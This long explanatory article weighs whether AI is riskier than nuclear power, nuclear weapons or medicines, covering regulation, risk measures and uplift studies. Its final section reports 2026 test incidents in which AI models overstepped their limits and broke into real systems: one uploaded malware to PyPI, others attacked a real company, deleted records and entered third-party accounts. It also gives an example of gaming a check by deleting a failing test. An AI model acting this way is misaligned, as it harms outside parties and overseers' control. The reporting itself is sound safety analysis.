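# Is AI a greater risk to society than nuclear technology or medicines? The case and the replies

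## The claim, and the technologies AI is compared with

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and governments have argued in public over whether artificial intelligence (AI) is a danger of the same order as nuclear weapons, and whether the law should treat it more like a new medicine than like ordinary software. Much of the argument goes back to the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...".

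The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology signed too. The organisers noted in their *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders did not sign.

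The sentence contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, and it proposes no law. It also doesn't put AI level with nuclear war. A signatory could think the chance of extinction was one in a thousand and still consider that high enough for a global priority. The press release made a stronger claim in its headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and some readers took the statement that way. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London policy institute Chatham House, wrote that the signatories had claimed AI was as great a threat to humanity as nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in the press release that people should now be having the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed.

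A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills very many people or ruins their lives, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.

### Three claims

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons or with medicines may be making any of three claims.

- The worst-case claim: the worst thing AI could do is as bad as nuclear war.
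- The expected-harm claim: AI's expected harm is greater than that of other technologies. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up.
- The control claim: the rules on AI are laxer than its risk warrants.

None of these follows from the others, and people do hold them separately.

Sam Altman, for example, accepted the worst-case claim but resisted the control claim. He signed the statement on extinction risk, and extinction is at least as bad as nuclear war. In the same month he told the US Senate that he supported licensing certain AI models. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reports that two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Senators also asked about a milder proposal, for a federal institute to set technical standards for AI. He said "I don't think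 we need it" but conceded that it could help, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*. He did not oppose all regulation, and his position has since shifted again. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he called the US government's review of a forthcoming OpenAI model a "productive process". None of this commits him to a view on expected harm.

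*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) quotes Elon Musk as saying that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, which is closer to the expected-harm claim. A person could agree with him and still reject the worst-case claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill a billion people. Its expected harm is a million deaths a year. Suppose also that the worst possible AI disaster has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year and would kill 100 million people. Its expected harm is two million deaths a year, twice that of nuclear war, even though it would kill one tenth as many people if it happened. The same person could also reject the control claim, for instance because they thought that further rules would not lower the probability.

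Afina and Lewis made only the control claim. In June 2023 they saw "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI, and regarded nuclear weapons as the known existential danger. Yet they wanted stricter oversight of AI because it was already doing harm, above all to ethnic minorities, people in developing countries and other vulnerable groups. They suggested a body similar to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with staged releases, audits and risk assessments. They thought people should examine the larger worries step by step as evidence came in.

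### How society controls the comparison technologies

Only states own nuclear weapons, and the main controls are agreements between states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most countries from acquiring such weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to civil reactors and research sites to check that nobody diverts material to a weapons programme. Inspection is feasible because a bomb needs special ingredients, such as plutonium or uranium enriched above 90 per cent, which inspectors can detect from minute traces. Software has no equivalent ingredient apart from the specialised chips it needs. Afina and Lewis judge the agency's record extraordinarily good, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. They name North Korea as the one country that continued its weapons programme after inspectors caught it. The United States also has its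 own agreements with nearly 50 countries, which, according to Klyman and Piliero, receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. These controls slow the spread of nuclear weapons but do not remove existing arsenals.

Nuclear power uses some of the same materials, but the danger is an accident at a commercial plant, so the controls apply to the company that runs it. In the United States a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to operate a reactor. The commission also examines and licenses control-room operators, keeps inspectors on site and can order a plant to shut down. Altman has suggested a similar commission for AI.

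Medicines are controlled mainly through pre-market approval, which means a company may sell a drug only after a regulator has accepted the company's evidence that it is safe and that it works. Much of the modern system dates from the thalidomide disaster, in which a drug caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies. The US Congress responded in 1962 with amendments that made rigorous clinical trials compulsory. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, points out that firms have a strong motive to comply, since they cannot sell the product without approval. It adds that the approval system also creates knowledge, citing the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who says nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Hinton is among those who want this kind of approval for AI.

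An aviation authority must approve the design of an airliner before the type can enter service. Each aircraft then needs its own certificate of airworthiness, and pilots and mechanics need licences. The US Federal Aviation Administration dates from a 1958 act. In the 1980s it issued guidance on safety assessment, under which engineers work through how each system can fail. Failures with worse consequences must be rarer. For a failure that would destroy the aircraft, the working figure is about one in a billion per flight hour.

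*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one aircraft departure in 25,000 in North America ended in a fatal crash in 1959, compared with about 1 in 29 million in the United States or the European Union in recent years. The paper credits regulation with much of this more than thousandfold improvement. The figures alone cannot separate the effect of regulation from that of better engines, navigation and training.

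### What frontier models can do, and the rules they face

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In December 2026 such models write software, work through long tasks on their own, prove new results in mathematics and find security flaws that experts had missed. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that risks once thought hypothetical have become documented incidents. Models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and entered outside databases without authorisation. OpenAI has rated Astra "critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. Under the company's rules, that level calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

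The heaviest binding rules are in the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission gained the power to enforce against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and must reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of such harm that include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and can order corrections. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Now Institute had complained in 2024 that rich technology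 firms treat fines as a budget line. A fine based on turnover grows with the firm, but it is imposed only after the firm has broken the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

California passed its own law, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold given in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), sets out four duties for certain developers of such models:

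- publish a framework on their website for how they manage risk;
- post a report before they make a new model available;
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office;
- report critical safety incidents.

"Catastrophic" has a much lower threshold here than in the debate about extinction. *California SB 53* (2025) sets it at death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage. New York and Illinois have since enacted comparable laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The United States also has a nominally voluntary federal review before release, which Conner calls de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

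Neither the European nor the Californian law obliges a developer to wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model. Reactors, medicines and airliners all face that requirement. (Some medical uses of AI do too, because the FDA regulates them as medical devices.)

One reason for the difference is that AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy like electricity. A trial can test a drug for its stated use, but the same AI model may write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that rules for the model as a whole therefore fall back on technical properties such as computing power, which are easy to measure but are often poor indicators of harm. California's threshold is a rule of this kind. Wang and colleagues would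 rather regulate the uses.

Ziosi and colleagues defend the light approach on different grounds. They argue that a law making companies disclose evidence is a sensible first step, because legislating too early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. They think further steps should follow.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use an AI system as a tool. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists make new drug compounds but could also help a terrorist make a nerve poison. In such a case, the system works as designed and the user is at fault.

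An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without anyone wishing harm. For example, a programmer might ask a system to make a failing software test pass, and the system might delete the test. Most such cases are a nuisance, but misalignment becomes dangerous when the system is very capable and can act in the world without someone checking each step.

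Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. It has no close counterpart among the four comparison technologies. A damaged reactor may be hard to shut down, but it does not act to prevent the shutdown. California law already includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user in its list of catastrophic risks.

### The replies

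People reject or qualify the warnings for different reasons. Technical optimists expect powerful AI and think ordinary engineering can keep it safe. People who take the normal-technology view expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and think familiar laws and institutions can govern it. Present-harms critics think AI's main dangers are already here, such as bias, fraud, job loss and concentrated power. Others point to the treatments, income and other benefits that people go without when rules hold back a useful technology.

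## What it means for one technology to be riskier than another

People measure risk in at least six ways, and the ranking of technologies can depend on which measure they use. Two people may disagree about whether AI is riskier than nuclear power only because they are using different measures.

### Six measures of risk

The simplest measure of a technology's risk is the number of deaths recorded so far. It requires no forecast, and it works well for frequent dangers, because next year's toll will probably be similar to last year's. But it can miss the risk of rare disasters. Almost no one considers nuclear weapons harmless, even though they have killed nobody in war since 1945.

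Expected harm, introduced above, also covers events that have never happened. For a list of possible harmful events in some period, the formula is:

Expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first event and h₁ is the number of people it would kill, and so on for all n events. By this formula, one accident that kills a thousand people is exactly as bad as a thousand accidents that kill one person each.

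The worst case is the largest h on the list, whatever its probability. Almost any technology has a terrible worst case if the analyst accepts a far-fetched enough chain of events, so this measure depends on which scenarios the analyst includes.

Safety engineers often prefer a curve that shows, for any number of deaths N, the yearly frequency F of events that kill at least that many people. Suppose one technology has a thousand accidents a year that kill one person each, and another has one accident every thousand years, on average, that kills a million. Both have an expected harm of 1,000 deaths a year. The curve for the frequent accidents starts at 1,000 a year for one death and is zero for any higher number. The curve for the rare accident stays flat at one in a thousand a year out to a million deaths, and that far end of the curve is called the tail risk.

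According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of its reactor safety targets, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested judging reactors this way in 1967. Farmer measured consequences by the amount of radioactive iodine released. Around 1980 the American company General Atomics proposed "limit lines", which set the highest acceptable frequency for each size of accident. One version allowed accidents causing 100 eventual cancer deaths at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. A stricter version allowed only 0.1 deaths at the same frequency. The thousandfold difference was a policy choice, since the physics was the same.

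Some regulators have wanted to give large accidents more weight than the expected-harm formula does. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If this is an exponent on the number of deaths in each accident, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 4,000 deaths, while a thousand accidents that kill one person each still count as 1,000.

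Reversibility is whether people can stop or undo the harm. A regulator can withdraw a medicine, but nobody can recall an AI model once people around the world have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Extinction is the least reversible harm, because no one would survive to undo it. Death tolls reveal little about whether harm can be reversed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's numerical safety goals leave out contaminated land, although its staff acknowledged in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how much such contamination could harm a society. In 2000 the staff advised against adding a goal for land contamination, partly because they could not predict it well enough.

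Finally, inherent risk, which exists before any safeguards, differs from residual risk, which remains after them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this distinction as standard in mature safety-critical industries. It matters here because nuclear power's accident record comes from an industry that has had licences and inspectors for decades. Comparing that record with lightly regulated AI may show which is more dangerous today, but not which would be more dangerous under equal regulation.

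AI developers often use a third baseline, marginal risk, which is the harm AI adds beyond what people could already do without it. But Ziosi and colleagues report that companies choose different starting points, including their own previous model or a competitor's. Comparing each new model with an existing one can hide a steady rise in risk. If each release were 10 per cent riskier than the last and every company judged that increase acceptable, the risk after 20 releases would be nearly seven times its original level.

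### The nuclear safety goals

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it. For the next two decades, regulators assumed that certain bad accidents would happen and made companies design for them. They had no method for calculating how likely those accidents were.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Engineers start with an outcome they want to avoid, such as damage to the reactor core, and work backwards through the combinations of broken parts, human errors and outside events that could cause it. They then estimate a probability for each and combine these probabilities to estimate how likely the outcome is.

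After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the advisory committee urged the NRC to set numerical goals. The commission adopted two in 1986:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

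The commission set these goals by allowing nuclear power to add at most a thousandth to the risks Americans already faced. It thought this increase was small enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry. Later industry guidance, which the commission endorsed with clarifications, expressed the goals as yearly risk limits of 1 in 2 million for early death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

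The commission also wanted the risk to society to be no greater than that of other ways to generate electricity. In 1980, the advisory committee had estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor produces in a year. It proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and a goal of fewer than two.

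The best-known figure is that a reactor's chance of core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. The advisory committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that a plant did much better, given earthquakes, sabotage and simultaneous failures. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, derived the same figure from its aim that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island should happen only about once in several decades across all the reactors it expected to operate. With 400 reactors, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 each means one such accident every 25 years on average.

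The 1986 policy omitted this figure, but in 1990 the commission called it a useful benchmark. The figure is not a licence condition. Core damage may not harm the public if the containment building holds. For accidents that release a lot of radiation, the commission suggested a limit of 1 in a million per year. Its staff then spent years trying to define a "large release" and gave up in 1993.

The goals also exclude sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the commission saw no basis for measuring those risks. Even in nuclear regulation, the dangers most like the misuse of AI are not quantified.

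### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation's figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s, as the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) recounts. British regulators reasoned as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10 per cent of them came from the design of aircraft systems. Such accidents should therefore happen less than once in 10 million hours.
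3. An aircraft had perhaps 100 different system failures that could cause a catastrophe. Dividing the allowance equally gave each of them one in a billion.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still uses the result, along with looser limits for less serious failures.

| Severity of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
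| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure that people sometimes quote as the acceptable chance of a plane crash applies to each kind of system failure separately. The FAA states that the figure is not a goal for the accident rate and that it covers only hazards that engineers can control statistically. The agency does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. To pass, a design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, except in very narrow circumstances.

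### Why AI has no such number

The Concorde calculation needed an accident rate, the share of accidents due to aircraft systems, and a rough count of the ways those systems could cause a catastrophe. Nobody has any of these for an AI catastrophe. None has happened, so there is no rate. There is also no obvious equivalent of the flight hour, because a model helping with homework for an hour poses a very different risk from one working unsupervised inside a company's network for an hour.

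AI's possible failures would be especially hard to list. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argue that nuclear and aerospace methods work because engineers can specify most failures in advance. But general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings, its decision-making is opaque, and its mistakes can look like correct answers.

Safety calculations also rely heavily on independent backups. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours for unrelated reasons, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. Copies of one AI model share the same flaws, so using one copy to check another may add far less protection than this arithmetic implies.

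AI companies mostly set capability thresholds. They name a capability a model might develop, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards if it does. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out outside conditions that affect its likelihood, such as who wants to attack and how. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer had not explicitly stated in its framework how much risk it would accept. It recommended setting a maximum risk for each kind of danger, preferably as a probability and a severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines thresholds in the same two terms.

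Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, reviewed the main regulatory frameworks in Europe, China and the United States and found that none of them put a number on acceptable risk. The California law described above defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe but leaves developers to set their own thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise finds no widely accepted test for when a risk becomes intolerable.

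Levy and Perl propose a way to quantify risk. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability for defined conditions, and statistical tests would then put an upper limit on the system's real failure rate. Levy and Perl demonstrate the idea on an automatic braking system, where it is fairly clear what counts as failure. Their tests cover random errors but not deliberate attacks, so they would not show how likely someone is to misuse a general-purpose model.

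Another method is to break a disaster into steps. For a cyberattack, an analyst might estimate the chance that a group attempts it, that a model gives essential help, that the safeguards fail, that the target's defences fail, and that the damage then spreads. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying them gives the overall probability. A Bayesian network is a more flexible version that analysts can update as evidence arrives. But many of the inputs come from expert judgement, and their errors multiply. If each of the five estimates were three times too high, the overall probability would be 243 times too high.

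Outsiders would struggle to check the inputs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he takes one in 10 million per year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown and concludes that the limit for extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. His meltdown figure is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage. The same reasoning would give an extinction limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million if it started from the NRC's figure.

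Other reasonable rules give very different answers. One starts from the looser General Atomics limit of 1 in 10,000 for 100 deaths and requires an accident ten times as deadly to be ten times as rare. For 8 billion deaths, that rule gives a limit of about one in 800 billion per year, and no one could show that any powerful technology met it.

### An illustration with expected deaths

Suppose that AI has a 1 per cent chance per decade of killing a tenth of the world's 8 billion people. These figures are illustrative and do not come from evidence. The expected harm is 0.01 × 800 million, or 8 million deaths per decade, which is 800,000 a year. If the probability is one in 100,000 instead, the expected harm falls to 8,000 deaths per decade, or 800 a year.

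Even medicines that regulators have approved kill many people. Lazarou, Pomeranz and Corey estimated in *Incidence of Adverse Drug Reactions in Hospitalized Patients* (1998) that drug reactions killed about 106,000 hospital patients in the United States in 1994. The estimate is old, disputed and limited to one country.

Nuclear power's toll is much smaller. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, estimated in 2005 that the accident would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. Averaged over the roughly 70 years of commercial nuclear power, that is about 57 deaths a year. Estimates that include people who received smaller doses are several times higher. The Atomic Industrial Forum's proposed ceiling of 0.1 deaths a year per 1,000 megawatts would allow about 40 deaths a year from the roughly 400,000 megawatts now installed worldwide.

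If the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people is 1 per cent, AI has a greater expected harm than medicines or nuclear power. If the probability is one in 100,000, AI ranks far below medicines but still above nuclear power. AI has the worst worst case at either probability, because 800 million deaths is far beyond any plausible toll from one medicine or one reactor. Medicines rank first by deaths recorded so far. These rankings leave out the lives that medicines save and the pollution that nuclear power avoids.

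We will not soon learn which probability is right by waiting. The chance of a decade without catastrophe is 99 per cent if the true risk is 1 per cent per decade, and 99.999 per cent if it is one in 100,000, so ten quiet years would be barely any evidence for one figure over the other. We can learn more from smaller incidents, but turning them into a probability of catastrophe requires a theory of how small failures grow into large ones. Researchers can count common side effects in drug trials, and airlines build up experience over millions of flight hours, but there are no comparable data on the end of civilisation.

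### Pascal's mugging

A well-known weakness of expected harm is that a large enough outcome can dominate the calculation even when it is extremely unlikely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this in 2009 with "Pascal's Mugging", a name coined by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times the money. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, so the mugger raises the offer. If Pascal puts the chance of repayment at one in a trillion, a promise of ten trillion times the wallet's contents makes the expected gain larger than the loss, so he follows the formula and hands over the wallet.

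Critics see the same pattern in some arguments about AI. If extinction would prevent the lives of 10 million billion future people, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it has an expected loss of 10 million lives. That is more than the 8 million in the example above, where the probability was 1 per cent. By this reasoning, a speculative danger could outrank almost any ordinary problem if its advocates imagined large enough stakes.

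One option is to ignore probabilities below some level, but someone could make almost any risk fall below the cut-off by dividing it into small enough pieces. A one-in-a-billion chance of disaster in a single hour seems negligible, but over a billion such hours the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent.

Those who worry about AI reply more directly that the probabilities they have in mind are not tiny. Some company heads have publicly given figures between 10 and 25 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would accept odds of one in ten from a plane, a drug or a reactor. At such odds, the deaths of people alive today are enough to support the argument, without counting trillions of future people.

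The sceptic can answer that nobody has measured these probabilities. Engineers base much of an aircraft's failure estimate on tests and service records, whereas a figure of 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe is a judgement. Putting a number on a claim doesn't make it credible, and if Pascal's mugger had said that he kept his promises 10 per cent of the time, Pascal would still have needed a reason to believe him.

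This is a good reason to distrust the exact figures and look at the arguments behind them, but not to treat the probability as zero, since a low estimate such as one in 100,000 hasn't been measured either. The mugging objection defeats a case for action that rests only on a tiny probability and a vast number of future lives, but it has little force against someone who offers serious grounds for a probability of 1 per cent.

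Regulators have acted without a measured probability before. US officials licensed reactors for almost two decades before the 1975 study, relying on containment buildings, distance from cities and cautious assumptions about accidents. A modern equivalent is robust decision-making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each policy against many futures and look for one that performs acceptably across most of them. Ziosi and colleagues consider its suitability for frontier AI largely untested.

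## The argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

People who fear a catastrophe from AI put their case in many ways, but most versions rest on four premises:

1. AI systems will match or exceed human experts in fields where expertise can do great damage, such as biology, computer security and AI research itself.
2. Some people will misuse these systems, or some of the systems will be misaligned.
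3. Defences will fail at some point.
4. The damage will be vast and hard to undo.

The conclusion is only that advanced AI *could* cause a catastrophe, so the premises don't have to be proven, just likely enough to take seriously. But doubts about them compound. If someone gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the overall probability is about 41 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it is one in 10,000.

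*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes disasters caused by misuse and accidents from those caused by AI systems that adopt goals at odds with human interests. The second route usually assumes an AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, or a superintelligence, which would far exceed people in nearly everything. Misuse requires much less capability, because a system that gives a malicious person good advice may be enough. Showing that superintelligence is far off therefore does not answer the argument about misuse.

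### Expert ability in dangerous fields

In June 2026 METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) reported that the model solved some tasks that no public model it had previously tested could solve. The tasks were too easy to find the limit of the model's abilities. Mythos 5 still misread subtle instructions at times, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not reliably carry out a frontier research project lasting several weeks by itself.

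AI research is on the list of dangerous fields because success there could speed up everything else. Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that an AI doesn't need every human ability to be dangerous. If one model matched the best AI researchers, its developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, and they might produce something much more capable within months. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

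Some sceptics reply that language models only predict the next word and so lack real intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that such models have no working picture of the physical world and that human-level AI will need a different design. Bengio answers that the danger depends on what a system can do, not on how it works. When GPT-4 was a leading model, he conceded that such systems reasoned and planned less well than people. That concession applies much less now that models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better, and it matters for biological attacks, which require practical laboratory work.

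### Misuse and marginal risk

People could find dangerous knowledge in textbooks and online long before AI, so what counts here is the marginal risk, or what AI adds. For one kind of attack, it is:

Marginal risk = (n₁ × p₁ × h₁) − (n₀ × p₀ × h₀)

Here n is the number of attempts, p is the chance that each succeeds and h is the number of people a successful attempt would kill. The first bracket describes the world with AI and the second describes the world without it. The result can be negative if AI helps defenders more than attackers.

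Suppose that 1,000 people attempt an attack, and that AI raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 0.1. If a successful attack kills ten people, AI has added 0.9 expected deaths. If it kills a million, AI has added 90,000. Researchers worry more about biology than about most other crimes because the same help from AI can lead to many more deaths.

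Swoboda and colleagues cite an early warning from chemistry, an experiment in which Urbina and colleagues used an AI system meant for finding medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Some were possibly deadlier than any known chemical weapon. But an attacker would still have much to do to turn a list of molecules into a weapon, and the experiment did not measure how much the list would help.

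Uplift studies try to measure how much AI helps people with tasks related to biological weapons. Researchers randomly assign people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI, then compare how well the two groups do. The results depend heavily on whether people do the tasks at a desk or in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a desk study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices who had only the internet. On three of the four tests for which expert scores existed, the novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. In a smaller trial in 2025, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, and those without it 25 per cent.

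In the laboratory, by contrast, AI gave novices no clear advantage. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted standard laboratory procedures. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence, against 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI could have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

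Sceptics take this as support for the old objection that the hard part of biology is manual skill, which people can't learn from text. The trial is good evidence for that in the case of novices using mid-2025 models. It doesn't cover the models of late 2026, or people who already have laboratory training and lack only specialised knowledge. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Dario Amodei says that Anthropic has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and has blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Attempts show that somebody wants to do harm but not how much the model would have helped.

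There is more evidence of real attacks in computer security. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mainly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*. The company attributed the attack to a Chinese state-backed group, which targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few.

The wider figures can support either side. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026), by the technology site Clubic, reports that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Yet the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

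If attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the flaws recorded in each year, they exploited about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026 and fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. The number of exploited flaws would then have roughly doubled along with the total, even if a sceptic is right that AI has mainly added flaws that nobody uses. However, many of the people who use AI to find flaws are defenders, who report them so that they can be fixed. The marginal risk depends on how much damage the exploited flaws did and how much the repairs prevented, and counts of flaws don't measure either.

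### When models broke into real systems

In 2026 AI companies found that their models had attacked real organisations during tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

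All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model had to find hidden data on a target machine. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The safeguards that normally stop Claude from hacking were off, which is standard in such tests.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed. It first looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI did not block. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
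- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties. It stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had failed to abort its task.

People had told the models that it was a simulation, which is the obvious defence of their behaviour. In July Anthropic leaned towards this view and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it later withdrew that judgement, at least for Mythos 5. Its researchers restarted the model from points partway through the run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped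 only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

Anthropic concluded that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Opus 4.7 was reckless in a different way, because it recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was permitted. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

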